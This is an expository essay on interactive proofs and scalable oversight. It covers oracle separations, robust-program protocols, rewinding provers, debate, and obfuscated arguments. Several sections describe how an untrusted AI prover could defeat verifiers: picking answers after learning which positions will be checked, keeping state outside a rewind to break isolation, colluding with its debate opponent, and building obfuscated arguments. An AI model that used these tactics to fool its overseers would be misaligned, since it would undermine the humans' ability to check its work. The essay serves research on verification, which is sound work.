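Spot checks work well for the count of voters because each entry can change it by only one. But changing a single account can give any ledger any total balance, so spot checks are much less reliable for the total.

Parity is the clearest case of an empty guarantee. Flipping any bit of a string changes whether its number of ones is even or odd, so every string is at most one flip away from having an even number of ones. No string of a million bits is 1%-far from even parity, so soundness doesn't require the verifier to reject any of them. A verifier that accepts every string without reading anything therefore meets the definition.

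To get the exact answer without a prover, the verifier must read every bit, because even one unread bit leaves the answer undetermined. With a prover, it must still read at least a third of the bits to keep the probability of each kind of error at or below 1/3.

Distance also counts every position equally, although users usually care about some positions more than others. An error rate of 1% may be tolerable in a mailing list, but a single false entry in a ledger can conceal a theft. A user who knows which entries matter to her can check them directly. Claims can sometimes be restated so that any violation must show up in many places, but this depends on how the data was recorded.

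The protocol cannot check that the look-ups are honest or that the string stays the same throughout the conversation. If the bank's own staff fetch the accounts the auditor names, the prover is answering the queries.

### Computations that ask questions as they run

A proof of proximity assumes that the data exist before the prover and verifier interact, but many computations gather data as they run. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a language model that writes a long legal contract. The contract is correct if a human expert would approve every passage. Nobody has recorded the expert's verdicts, and collecting them all is the work that the verifier hopes to avoid. Formally, the computation is a program that can query an oracle (here, the expert) as it runs, and its later queries may depend on earlier answers.

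Interactive proofs exist for every claim that a computer can decide with polynomial memory, a theorem known as IP = PSPACE. The theorem's proof does not work for programs that call an oracle. It turns a program into a logical formula and the formula into a polynomial, in which "x and y" becomes xy, "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), and "not x" becomes 1 − x. These expressions give the usual answers for zeros and ones, but they also have values for other numbers. At the point (10, 4), "x or y" becomes 1 − (−9)(−3) = −26, or 71 modulo 97. The verifier can therefore do the last check of the sum-check protocol from the formula alone, without going through every combination of zeros and ones, of which there are 2^100 for a formula with 100 variables.

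Instead of "x or y", the question could be whether the expert would approve passage xy of a contract, where x and y are binary digits. The contract has passages 00, 01, 10 and 11 but no passage (10, 4), so the expert has no verdict to give there, and an invented one would almost certainly disagree with the polynomial. The verifier could work out the polynomial's value there from the verdicts on all four passages, but with 100 digits that would take 2^100 questions.

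This shows only that one proof fails. Chang and colleagues ruled out every other protocol in 1994, using a random oracle, which answers every possible question according to coin tosses made in advance. As Istrate (2026) recounts in *Separations with Immunity Relative to a Random Oracle in Computational Complexity*, they showed that with probability 1 some claims have no interactive proof, even though their negations have short written proofs. A machine with polynomial memory and the same oracle can decide all such claims by trying every possible written proof of the negation. Interactive proofs therefore cover strictly less than PSPACE relative to a random oracle.

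The other half of the theorem still holds. A machine with polynomial memory can decide any problem that has an interactive proof, because it can go through all possible conversations and work out the prover's best replies. This argument works with or without an oracle. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, writing when the converse was new, describe this half as long known.

Istrate gives a proof of the separation that needs only counting. Suppose about 21 million 40-bit questions are arranged in 2^20 = 1,048,576 groups of 20, and the claim is that no group consists entirely of yes answers. For a random oracle this is true about 37% of the time. If it's false, a prover can show that by naming a group. Suppose also that a verifier asks at most 1,000 questions and, with some prover's help, accepts the claim with probability above 2/3 when it is true. Its questions fall in at most 1,000 groups, so at most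 3,000 groups can each have a chance of 1/3 or more of being queried. If we change all the answers in any one of the other million or so groups to yes, the claim becomes false, but the same prover still gets it accepted with probability above 1/3. The verifier does even worse with longer questions, because the number of groups grows exponentially and its running time does not.

Istrate also proves the stronger result that, with probability 1, there is a claim of this type for which no interactive proof handles an infinite subset of the true instances. Even a verifier restricted to easy cases can therefore handle only finitely many true instances of that claim.

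The result of Chang and colleagues also refuted an old conjecture that whatever holds relative to a random oracle holds without one. IP and PSPACE are equal when there is no oracle, but they differ relative to almost every oracle. An impossibility result about oracles therefore applies to verifiers that can't see inside the source of their answers, and we can infer little from it about verifiers that can.

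### One flipped answer

The verifier in this separation faces exponentially many answers. A client who delegates a long computation has the more modest goal of checking t steps, which may include up to t queries, while making far fewer than t queries itself. Ordinary delegation achieves similar savings in running time.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) show in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that this is impossible in general. For every reasonable time bound t, they construct a computation of about t steps with a random oracle for which the number of questions the verifier asks the oracle cannot grow more slowly than t. This holds even if the verifier runs for longer than the computation, reads messages longer than t, and converses with the prover over many rounds. It also holds for protocols with only computational soundness. They report that Chiesa and Liu proved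 a similar limit in 2020 for written proofs that a verifier samples in a few places. For some computations with a random oracle, the verifier of such a proof must run for a time proportional to t.

Parity shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose a program asks a million fixed questions and reports whether the number of yes answers is even. Suppose also that an honest prover can get the claim that the number is even accepted with probability at least 2/3, averaged over the oracles for which it is true.

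1. Start with a random oracle for which the number of yes answers is even. Pick one of the million questions at random and flip its answer. The number is now odd, and the new oracle is as likely as any other with an odd number.
2. A cheating prover with access to the new oracle runs the honest prover's program. Whenever the program asks the chosen question, the cheating prover flips the answer back.
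3. The conversation goes exactly as it would have gone with the old oracle, unless the verifier asks the chosen question itself. If it asks v questions, that happens with probability at most v/1,000,000.
4. The verifier therefore accepts a false claim with probability at least 2/3 − v/1,000,000. To get this down to 1/3, it must ask 333,334 questions.

The two-worlds argument might not apply to a prover with limited computing power, since such a prover may be unable to imitate an honest one. Here, the cheating prover does the same work as the honest one and flips one bit, so no assumption about which computations are hard for provers will stop it.

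Barbara and colleagues prove a second theorem, for claims that some hidden solution exists. Each possible solution is a string of t bits with its own set of questions, and it is correct if the oracle answers all of them with a 0. The verifier may now ask many more than t questions, as long as the number is polynomial in t, but it needs the prover to tell it where to look. Suppose t = 1,000, the prover sends 100 bits, and the verifier asks a billion questions. Across all 2^100 possible messages, the verifier can reach at most about 2^130 questions, but there are 2^1000 possible solutions. For almost all of them, no message would lead the verifier to ask even one of their questions. The total length of the prover's messages must therefore be at least proportional to t, roughly the length of the solution itself, whereas 20 bits are enough to point to one overdrawn account in a million.

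Both theorems concern oracles whose answers are unrelated to each other. Barbara and colleagues note that short arguments exist for some oracles with more structure, such as oracles that sign their answers or whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Chen and colleagues obtain proofs with few questions for robust computations, whose output, unlike parity, stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change.

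### The relativisation heuristic

A result about proofs relativises if it still holds when all parties, and the computation they are checking, can call any oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. In 2025 the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute made relativising a criterion for research on overseeing AI systems. Under its rule, a theorem about interactive proofs matters for AI safety only if it relativises.

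This is because the verifier in such research is often a person, and people resemble oracles. One can ask an expert whether a passage is acceptable, but nobody can write her judgement as a circuit or evaluate it at the point (10, 4), so a protocol that requires either step will not work with her as the judge.

The team presents the rule as a heuristic and allows for exceptions. They have not defined exactly what makes a result non-relativising, and they think someone may find an application that breaks the rule. They would partly welcome that, because techniques that don't relativise are often more powerful. The rule is also meant for messy settings where the verifier is something like a human. Other techniques may be used when a stronger verifier is available. The team's example is the work of Amit and colleagues on self-proving models, where the verifier can check a greatest common divisor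 without relying on anyone's judgment.

It is less clear whether a human judge is enough like a random oracle for the impossibility theorems to apply, because an expert's verdicts on two similar passages are usually related, and a protocol might exploit that. Fragile computations are not limited to contrived examples that nobody would train a model on, such as whether the number of approved passages is even. The claim "the expert would approve every passage" is false if she would reject even one, so it is as hard to spot-check as "no account is overdrawn". That may well be the claim that matters for a contract in which a single bad clause could ruin the client.

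The team proposes adding a second prover who argues against the first. This method, called debate, does relativise. They also stress that relativising is necessary but not sufficient. An oracle that both parties can call represents human intuition and its limits, but an AI system may also rely on intuitions of its own that it can't break down into steps, and modelling those takes a second oracle. The expert can also be wrong. If she would approve a clause that a court would strike down, a sound proof about her verdicts will still show that she would approve it.

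## One untrusted prover and an oracle: conditions that restore soundness

Debate relies on at least one of its two provers being honest. To avoid that assumption, Chen and colleagues kept a single untrusted prover and narrowed the claims it has to prove. No protocol can efficiently verify every program that queries an oracle, but they show that efficient verification is possible if the program tolerates some wrong answers from the oracle, or if the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial.

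### Programs that tolerate wrong answers

A program is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If a program asks an expert a million yes-or-no questions and is 5%-robust, changing its output takes more than 50,000 wrong answers. The prover claims an output, and the verifier wants to check it without asking the expert a million questions. The simplest protocol of Chen and colleagues uses hashing.

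1. The prover runs the program, puts all the questions to the expert and lists each question with its answer. It hashes the list into a Merkle tree and sends the root, which commits it to this list.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that the program, when fed the answers on the list, asks the questions on the list and produces the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks positions at random, and the prover reveals those entries along with the hashes that connect them to the root.
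4. The verifier puts the revealed questions to the expert and rejects if any answer differs from the list.

Step 2 doesn't involve the expert, since the answers are now ordinary data. It shows that the list leads to the output, but the prover could have made the answers up. Step 4 tests for that. If the output is false, more than 50,000 answers on the list are wrong, and 90 random checks miss all of them with probability 0.95^90, or about 1%. (Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks, here 40, which would miss them about 13% of the time.)

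The same 90 checks are much weaker when a false output needs fewer wrong answers:

| Wrong answers among a million | Chance that 90 checks miss them all |
|---|---|
| 50,001 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 | 99.99% |

The last row is the case of a contract in which the expert would reject exactly one passage.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, and an output that a few mistakes could overturn isn't very meaningful. They suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust.

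Redundancy protects against mistakes, but a fragile claim still takes many checks to verify. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and exactly one is bad. With one expert, the verifier must check 990 answers to find the false one with 99% probability. If eleven experts vote on each passage and all agree, the prover must falsify six votes to hide the bad passage, but the list grows to 11,000 votes and the verifier needs about 5,900 checks. Adding more experts would raise that number further, because the list grows as fast as the number of votes the prover has to falsify.

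### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Hashing gives only computational soundness. Chen and colleagues also have protocols, built on proofs of proximity, that are sound against every prover. The prover treats its list of questions and answers as the data and proves that the list leads to the claimed output. A proof of proximity ends with the verifier reading a few entries of the data. Here the verifier has no copy of the data, so it asks the prover for those entries and checks the answers with the expert. If the program's questions are all fixed in advance, an ordinary delegation proof can then show that these are the questions the program asks.

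Many programs choose later questions based on earlier answers, which gives a dishonest prover a chance to cheat. Suppose a program asks a million questions in a first round and uses the answers to select a questionnaire of another million questions for a second round. Changing any first-round answer changes the questionnaire. The expert would say yes to 40% of the questions on every questionnaire, but the positions of the yes answers differ from one questionnaire to the next. The program approves the contract only if most second-round answers are yes, so it should reject this one. The program is also 5%-robust, because overturning the verdict takes more than 100,000 wrong answers out of two million.

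The prover claims that every second-round answer is yes, and the verifier asks for ten of them. On any one questionnaire, the chance that all ten true answers are yes is 0.4^10, or about 1 in 9,500. But the prover can reach a million questionnaires by changing one first-round answer, and on about 105 of them all ten true answers are yes. If it picks one of those, the expert confirms all ten answers, and the questions follow from the prover's first-round list. Spot checks will almost certainly miss the one false entry in that list.

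The attack works because the prover can choose its first-round list after it learns which positions the verifier will check. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues make the prover send a checksum for each round at the start. For the list 3, 5, 2, 7, the checksum modulo 97 could be the sum, 17, together with a weighted sum, 3 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 7 = 47. Two different lists that each have at most one wrong entry differ from each other in one or two places. If they differ in one place, their sums differ. If they differ in two places and their sums agree, the two differences cancel out, but the weighted sums differ because the two places have different weights. The checksum therefore fixes which of these lists the prover can use.

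The prover can still send the checksum of a false list, but it then has to keep to that list and the questionnaire that follows from it. In the example, its chance of passing the ten checks drops from near certainty to about 1 in 9,500.

The verifier works backwards from the last round of questions to the first. At each step the prover shows that the questions just checked follow from earlier answers, and that those answers match the checksums. This gives the verifier a few earlier entries to check next. First-round questions don't depend on any answers, so an ordinary delegation proof finishes the check. Checksums get longer as the program tolerates more errors. Allowing for one error took two numbers, and allowing for 100,000 takes 200,000 in each round.

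### What the protocols cost

In the table below, the program asks the oracle ℓ questions in d rounds, the circuit that describes the program has D layers, and the program's input has length n. Where σ appears, the soundness error is 2^−σ. All figures leave out logarithmic factors and the length of the questions.

| Setting | Sound against | Verifier's oracle questions | Verifier's running time | Rounds of conversation |
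|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust program, questions settled in advance | Every prover | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | D |
| Robust program, later questions depend on answers | Every prover | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Robust program, with hashing | Provers with limited computing power | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle | Provers with limited computing power | 1 | n | Logarithmic |

The number of oracle queries needed for checking depends on ε but not on ℓ. A program that makes a billion queries needs no more checks than one that makes a million, provided both are equally robust.

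With a million questions, 5% robustness and 20 layers, the term εℓD is a million, so the first two protocols save the expert's time but not the verifier's. A program that tolerates 5% of wrong answers also tolerates 0.1%, so the verifier can run the protocol with ε at 0.1%. This reduces the term to 20,000 but requires 50 times as many questions to the expert. The protocol with hashing avoids the term but relies on a cryptographic assumption.

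### An oracle that is a polynomial

The last row of the table covers fragile programs too, because its restriction applies to the oracle. Suppose the oracle returns z² + 3 modulo 97 for any number z, and a program queries it on 4 and 6. The true answers are 19 and 39.

1. The prover writes the questions as a polynomial, G(i) = 2 + 2i, which equals 4 at i = 1 and 6 at i = 2. The answers then also form a polynomial, F(i) = 4i² + 8i + 7, which equals 19 at 1 and 39 at 2.
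2. The prover commits to both polynomials and proves that the program, with these questions and answers, gives the claimed output. The commitment works like a Merkle root but lets the prover reveal a polynomial's value at any point.
3. The verifier picks a random point, say 10, and the prover reveals that G(10) = 22 and F(10) = 2.
4. The verifier asks the oracle about 22 and gets 2, since 22² + 3 = 487, which is 2 modulo 97.

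To change the second answer from 39 to 40, the prover needs a different polynomial of degree at most 2, which can agree with F at no more than two of the 97 points. The two polynomials differ at the other 95 or more, so a single oracle query at a random point will almost always catch the false answer. This works even for parity, where spot checks of ordinary answers fail. Chen and colleagues use a field so large that the chance of picking a point where the polynomials agree is negligible.

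The program never queried 22, though, so the oracle has to answer queries that had no meaning in the original task. Aaronson and Wigderson introduced the theory behind this extra access in 2009 and called it algebrization. Chen, Chiesa and Spooner give the main example in *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds*. Any claim that a machine with polynomial memory can decide by querying an oracle has an interactive proof in which the verifier can query a low-degree extension of that oracle. IP = PSPACE therefore algebrizes, although it does not relativize. In the contract example, algebrization assumes that someone supplies the missing verdict on passage (10, 4).

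That is a strong assumption. Chen, Chiesa and Spooner illustrate this with an oracle that has one extra position, where it returns the sum of all its other answers. A single question there can replace 2^m ordinary questions, where m is the number of bits in a question, but someone must have computed the sum beforehand.

Chen and colleagues suggest that databases, including the web, could serve as low-degree oracles, since any table has a low-degree extension. A computer can calculate one value of the extension of a company's billion invoices by reading them all, but nobody has a complete, agreed-upon copy of the web.

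Whoever computes the extension also has to be trustworthy. A prover who computed it could use a table with one altered invoice, and spot checks against the paper invoices would almost certainly miss the change. Chen, Chiesa and Spooner mention a trusted party or a hardware token as the supplier of a random oracle, and an independent archive could supply the extension for real records. The archive would only compute weighted sums, a simple job that is the same for every client, while the prover did the work specific to each program. The client would have to trust the archive, but that may be much better than trusting the prover.

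If the source is a known program, one can turn its circuit into a polynomial directly, but the degree roughly doubles with each layer. Chen, Chiesa and Spooner report that widely used hash functions have between 25 and about 3,000 layers, and even 25 layers give a degree of about 33 million. A human expert has neither a table nor a circuit. Chen and colleagues leave open whether their method extends to other oracles that a machine-learning model could learn to imitate.

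### Rewinding the prover

When the prover is an AI model, the verifier may control the computer that runs it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this control to get a stronger protocol for robust programs. The verifier can save the prover's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different question, so the prover has no memory of the first.

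For example, suppose four countries all border each other, and a prover claims to have coloured them with three colours so that neighbours always differ, which is impossible. If the verifier asks for the colours of two neighbours in one conversation, the prover can name two different colours and pass every time. But if the verifier restores the prover's state between the questions, the answer for each country can depend only on that country. The prover's answers then amount to a fixed colouring, in which at least one of the six borders has the same colour on both sides. Asking about a random border exposes the false claim with probability at least 1/6, so the prover's chance of passing a hundred such tests is at most about 1 in 80 million.

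In the full protocol, the prover computes a long record of the program's run, including all the oracle's answers, and encodes it so that the verifier can check it by reading a few places. The prover never sends the record. Before each reading, the verifier rewinds the prover to the moment it fixed the record, so no answer can depend on what else the verifier has read. This rewinding replaces the Merkle root, so the protocol needs no cryptography.

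The protocol is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power. The verifier processes the program once in advance. After that, its running time depends on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε, and only slightly on the size of the program. The honest prover's running time is proportional to the size of the program.

The guarantee is still weaker than ordinary soundness, because it covers only provers that the verifier can fully rewind. Guan and colleagues stress that storage outside the saved state breaks it. If the prover of the impossible colouring can write "France is red" in a file that survives the restoration, it can read the file afterwards and answer that Germany is blue. A network connection or a shared log could carry the same information. The verifier therefore has to know every place the prover can write to, which may be hard to establish for a model that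 uses tools.

A prover restored to an earlier state resembles a second prover in a separate room. Guan and colleagues show that any proof with several provers who cannot communicate can be turned into a rewindable proof with the same soundness error. The prover's runs must be isolated from each other as securely as separate provers are.

### A test on handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that takes six nonzero pixels of an image and a candidate digit, and outputs yes if that digit is its best guess from those pixels. It identifies the right digit in 59.4% of random six-pixel views. Each program took one image and a fixed set of random views, queried the oracle on every view, and accepted the candidate digit if more than half of the answers were yes.

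The experiments used 50 images and programs with between 2^8 (256) and 2^26 (about 67 million) views. One image had too few distinct views for the second-largest size, and three had too few for the largest. Median robustness was between 0.30 and 0.32 at every size, so in a typical image about 80% of views voted for the winning digit. The protocol ran once per image and size, with a soundness error of 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. That figure comes from the proof, because it is too small to measure by experiment. The verifier accepted the honest prover in every run.

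| Views | Verifier's oracle questions | Time to compute directly | Verifier's time, relative to direct computation | Prover's time, relative to direct computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^8 | 76 | 0.064 μs | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 2^16 | 76 | 14.9 μs | 46 times | 117 times |
| 2^22 | 76 | 953 μs | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| 2^24 | 78 | 3.83 ms | 0.39 times | 59 times |
| 2^26 | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12 times | 59 times |

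The verifier made a median of about 76 queries to the oracle, and this stayed between 74 and 80 as the number of views grew by a factor of 262,144. At the largest size, direct computation needs 840,000 times as many. Checking became faster than computing at about seven million views. The threshold is that high because the oracle's answers were already in a table, where a look-up takes a fraction of a nanosecond. With a slower oracle, such as an expert or a large model, checking would become faster than computing at far fewer views.

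In a second experiment, Guan and colleagues compared rewinding with Flock, a fast cryptographic proof system, on an ordinary computation without an oracle. The rewindable prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, partly because it had nothing to hash. It could also work at a lower security level because a cheating prover gets only one attempt per run, with the verifier watching, whereas in Flock it can try repeatedly in private until it finds a proof that passes.

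Guan and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their digit experiment. They selected images whose smallest program had a robustness of at least 1/8, so the results don't show that other images, or more complex tasks, are robust. The views were random, whereas in the debate experiment that inspired the test, the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. Their accounting left out saving and restoring the prover, but with a real model each restoration means copying its state, and the protocol restores it before every reading. The most serious limitation is that a majority vote doesn't need a prover. A verifier could estimate the result by polling about as many views as it checks in the protocol. A prover becomes necessary when a program processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, which these programs didn't do.

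### When could a verifier know the margin?

All the protocols for robust programs take ε as given. Chen and colleagues require robustness on every input, while Guan and colleagues require it only on the input at hand. The weaker requirement is more realistic, since a majority vote can be robust on one input and almost tied on another. But the verifier still has to know whether its input is robust.

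Suppose a program reports whether most of a million answers are yes, and the prover lies about the result.

| True vote | Answers the prover must change | Checks for a 1% risk | Poll without a prover, for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 100,000 | 44 | About 130 answers |
| 50.1 to 49.9 | 1,000 | About 4,600 | About 575,000 answers |

The prover is most useful when the vote is close, because the number of checks grows as 1/ε, while the size of a poll grows roughly as 1/ε². However, a verifier who expects a vote of 60 to 40 and makes only 44 checks will accept a false result 96% of the time if the vote was really 50.1 to 49.9.

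Guan and colleagues calculated the robustness of their programs exactly, but they used the full set of votes, which the protocol is meant to avoid collecting. For a simple count with questions fixed in advance, the verifier can instead read the margin from the prover's own list, so it needs no assumption about the true vote. If the list has 600,000 yes answers when yes did not in fact win, at least 100,000 entries are false, and 44 checks are enough. If it has 501,000, the verifier makes 4,600 checks. A dishonest prover who wants fewer checks has to claim a wider margin, which takes more false entries.

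This doesn't work for programs that choose their questions as they go. In the two-round example, one wrong answer leads to a questionnaire that the expert has never seen. Whether the verdict would stay the same depends on answers that nobody has listed, and there are a million such questionnaires. The verifier could rely on experience with similar inputs, but a dishonest prover can answer honestly on inputs with wide margins and cheat only on close ones.

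Guan and colleagues define an oracle as a fixed function, which always gives the same answer to the same question, but a human expert may not be so consistent. If she changes her mind on 1% of questions between the prover's consultation and the verifier's, a verifier that makes 90 checks will find at least one mismatch, and so reject an honest prover, about 60% of the time. With 5% robustness, the verifier could instead make 400 checks and allow up to ten mismatches, which keeps the chances of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting both at around 1%. This takes more of the expert's time, and it works only if she changes her answers at a rate well below the program's robustness.

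The verifier also needs a description of the program. Nobody knows how to describe some tasks, and Chen and colleagues list these as an open problem. For example, a client who wants a good contract may have no program that determines from an expert's answers whether the contract is good. In that case, the prover has no computation to prove correct.

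## Two competing provers and a judge who can check one point

Suppose a contract has a thousand passages and the expert would reject exactly one. Protocols with a single prover have trouble with this case because random checks will probably miss the bad passage. A second prover who gains when the claim fails could name that passage, and the verifier would then need to ask the expert only about it. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, which is based on this idea, as a way to supervise AI systems. By convention, Alice defends the claim, Bob attacks it, and the verifier is called the judge.

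### A formula that is already a game

Unlike the proof of IP = PSPACE, debate never needs the oracle's answer at a point where the oracle has none, such as (10, 4). Any problem decidable with polynomial memory can be rewritten as a quantified formula of the form "there is an x such that for every y there is a z, and so on, such that some condition holds."

Suppose a client wants to know whether any of ten penalty clauses would work. A clause works if, for each of ten possible breaches, the expert would find at least one of ten remedies fair. The claim involves 1,000 combinations of clause, breach and remedy.

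1. Alice picks a clause.
2. Bob picks a breach.
3. Alice picks a remedy.
4. The judge asks the expert whether this combination is fair. Alice wins if it is.

If the claim is true, Alice can pick a clause for which every breach Bob might pick has a fair remedy. If it is false, Bob can answer any clause she picks with a breach that has no fair remedy. The prover who is right can therefore always win, and the expert answers one question. The game works the same way whether step 4 is a calculation or a call to an oracle, so the result relativises. With any oracle, debates before a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem that a machine with polynomial memory and the same oracle can decide. They can't decide any other problems, which is also true with a single prover.

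The provers have to play perfectly, which is difficult in a long game. Alice can search 1,000 combinations, but a game with a hundred moves and ten options at each has 10^100 lines of play. The 2018 result assumes provers with unlimited computing power.

### Ten halvings

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies provers with realistic limits. The provers make claims about the output of a program that may call an oracle at any step. The honest prover needs little more time than running the program takes, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

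For example, a program asks an expert about 1,024 passages in turn and counts her objections. The expert would object only to passage 700, so the true count is 1, but Alice claims it is 0. At each stage, Alice states the count halfway through the disputed range of passages, and Bob says which half is wrong.

| Halving | Midpoint | Alice's count | True count | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
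| 1 | 512 | 0 | 0 | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | 0 | 1 | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | 0 | 0 | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | 0 | 1 | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | 0 | 0 | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | 0 | 0 | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | 0 | 0 | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | 0 | 1 | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | 0 | 0 | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | 0 | 0 | 700 |

Alice has committed to the count staying at 0 in step 700. The judge asks the expert about passage 700, the expert objects, and Alice loses. Alice could have given the true count of 1 at step 768, but then she would have had to defend a later fall from 1 to 0, which no step can produce. Bob can always choose a false half, because if both halves of a stretch were right, the whole would be right too.

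For a program with T steps and memory S, the honest provers need time of order T log T, and the judge needs time of order S log T and a fixed number of oracle queries. The judge's time depends on S because each midpoint is a full record of the program's memory at that moment. In this example the memory holds only a count, but it could hold millions of numbers.

A second protocol avoids this problem. Alice writes out every step, Bob points to a faulty line, and the judge reads only that line and the lines it depends on. The provers and the judge may also use cross-examination, which means questioning separate copies of Alice or Bob that cannot communicate. With a language model, they can do this by deleting the earlier messages before asking again. Cross-examination resembles rewinding and needs the same isolation between runs.

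Both protocols work even for parity. With one prover, the judge has to ask roughly a third of the questions itself, but with two provers it has to ask only one question, because Bob can point to a false answer.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits that the judge has to read. For a circuit of 1,024 gates, ten bits identify the gate that Bob disputes, and three more give its claimed output and its two inputs. In general, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough for a circuit with s gates. This is hard to improve on by much. A judge who reads 19 bits, choosing each after seeing the last, can reach at most 524,287 different positions across all possible sequences of answers, so a result that depends on a million inputs needs at least 20 bits. But bits are a crude measure of a person's effort, since a single bit may be the expert's verdict on a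 page of dense legal prose.

### Judges whose answers vary

Human raters disagree, so the 2023 paper also covers oracles that answer yes to each question with some fixed probability. In its example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and has to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw.

1. Alice states the probability that a rater would find such a flaw in a given study, say 3/4.
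2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop any whole part, so the result is random if either of them is honest. The answer counts as yes if the result is at most 3/4.
3. Bob accepts this or stops the debate to dispute the probability.
4. If he disputes it, the judge polls raters on that one question. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 3/4.

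If Bob never objects, the program's final result stands.

Errors too small to notice can add up over a long program. Suppose a program approves a contract only if each of 1,000 passages gets a yes from a randomly chosen rater, and each passage has a 99.9% chance of a yes. The contract then passes 37% of the time. If Alice claims the chance is 99.99% for each passage, it passes 90% of the time. To catch her, the judge would need several thousand ratings of a single passage.

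The theorem therefore needs a limit on how fast errors grow. A program is K-Lipschitz if shifting the oracle's probabilities by at most δ always changes the program's chance of outputting yes by less than Kδ. For the contract above, K is at least about 600. For a majority vote over many passages, where each rating is yes with probability 0.6, K is about 10, because the probabilities must shift by about 0.1 to overturn the result.

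For a K-Lipschitz program, the number of oracle queries the judge needs is proportional to K² and doesn't depend on the number of steps. The judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the protocol widens the gap. This saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is not the case for the contract. With the constants printed in the paper, the judge collects about 20 million ratings even when K is 1. A version checked with the proof assistant Lean has different constants. A tighter analysis would presumably reduce the number of ratings greatly, but growth with K² is natural because estimating a probability twice as precisely takes four times as many samples.

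### What the judge still has to supply

Debate works only if one prover argues for the truth and can find the fault, though the judge does not need to know which prover that is. If both provers have learned to cooperate, Bob can dispute passage 12, which has no error, and the judge will find nothing wrong with it and accept the false count. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) similarly says that a model has reason to be truthful if it knows that its opponent can catch a lie and refute it convincingly.

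The oracle's answer at the disputed point also has to be right. Suppose all 1,024 passages are sound, but the expert would mistakenly object to passage 300. A random check would hit that passage about once in a thousand tries, but Bob can steer the debate there every time, and an honest Alice will lose. A judge's rare mistakes are therefore more dangerous in debate than in spot checks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can tolerate an oracle that errs on a limited set of questions. Their model also assumes that both provers can predict human judgements very accurately, which they say may overestimate what AI systems can do.

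A second prover does not remove the need to observe the world either. The argument from two worlds still holds, because the dishonest prover in each world can argue exactly as an honest one would in the other. The judge hears the same debate in both worlds, so it can tell them apart only by making its own observation.

Debate helps the judge choose where to look. If one account in a million is overdrawn, Bob names it, and the judge can confirm it with a single look-up. For the lorry said to have crossed a bridge last March, Alice and Bob may narrow their dispute to whether one photograph is genuine, but someone still has to be able to examine the photograph. If only the bridge itself is left to check, looking at it now will not show whether the lorry crossed.

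### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out her whole argument. The original, more ambitious hope was that debaters would break a claim into subclaims and expand only the branch in dispute, so that a judge could check arguments far too long to write down. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious obstacle to this, which they called the obfuscated argument problem.

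One illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has published. Suppose Alice claims that this number is prime. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob can use a quick test to find that the number is not prime, so he knows that one range must contain a factor, but he cannot tell which without making progress on factoring the number. The smaller factor is below 2^1024, so halving the range about 1,024 times would leave a single candidate, which the judge could check with one division. But if Bob has to guess at every stage, his chance of arriving at the factor is about 1 in 2^1024.

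Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work in practice, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They were more worried by debates between people about physics problems, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every question they studied. The debater keeps adding relevant-sounding subclaims that are about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, and eventually either is defending a true claim or has enough false assumptions to support the answer.

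Honest arguments were also long and fragile, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find any flaw in it, either because the argument is short or because it fails only when many steps are wrong.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob the easier job of estimating how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice has to pick a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low.

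Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob therefore gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. Her subclaim is probably true, in which case Bob is off by ten percentage points. If she repeats the trick one level down, he is off by one. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she earns very little from an argument whose flaw she cannot find either.

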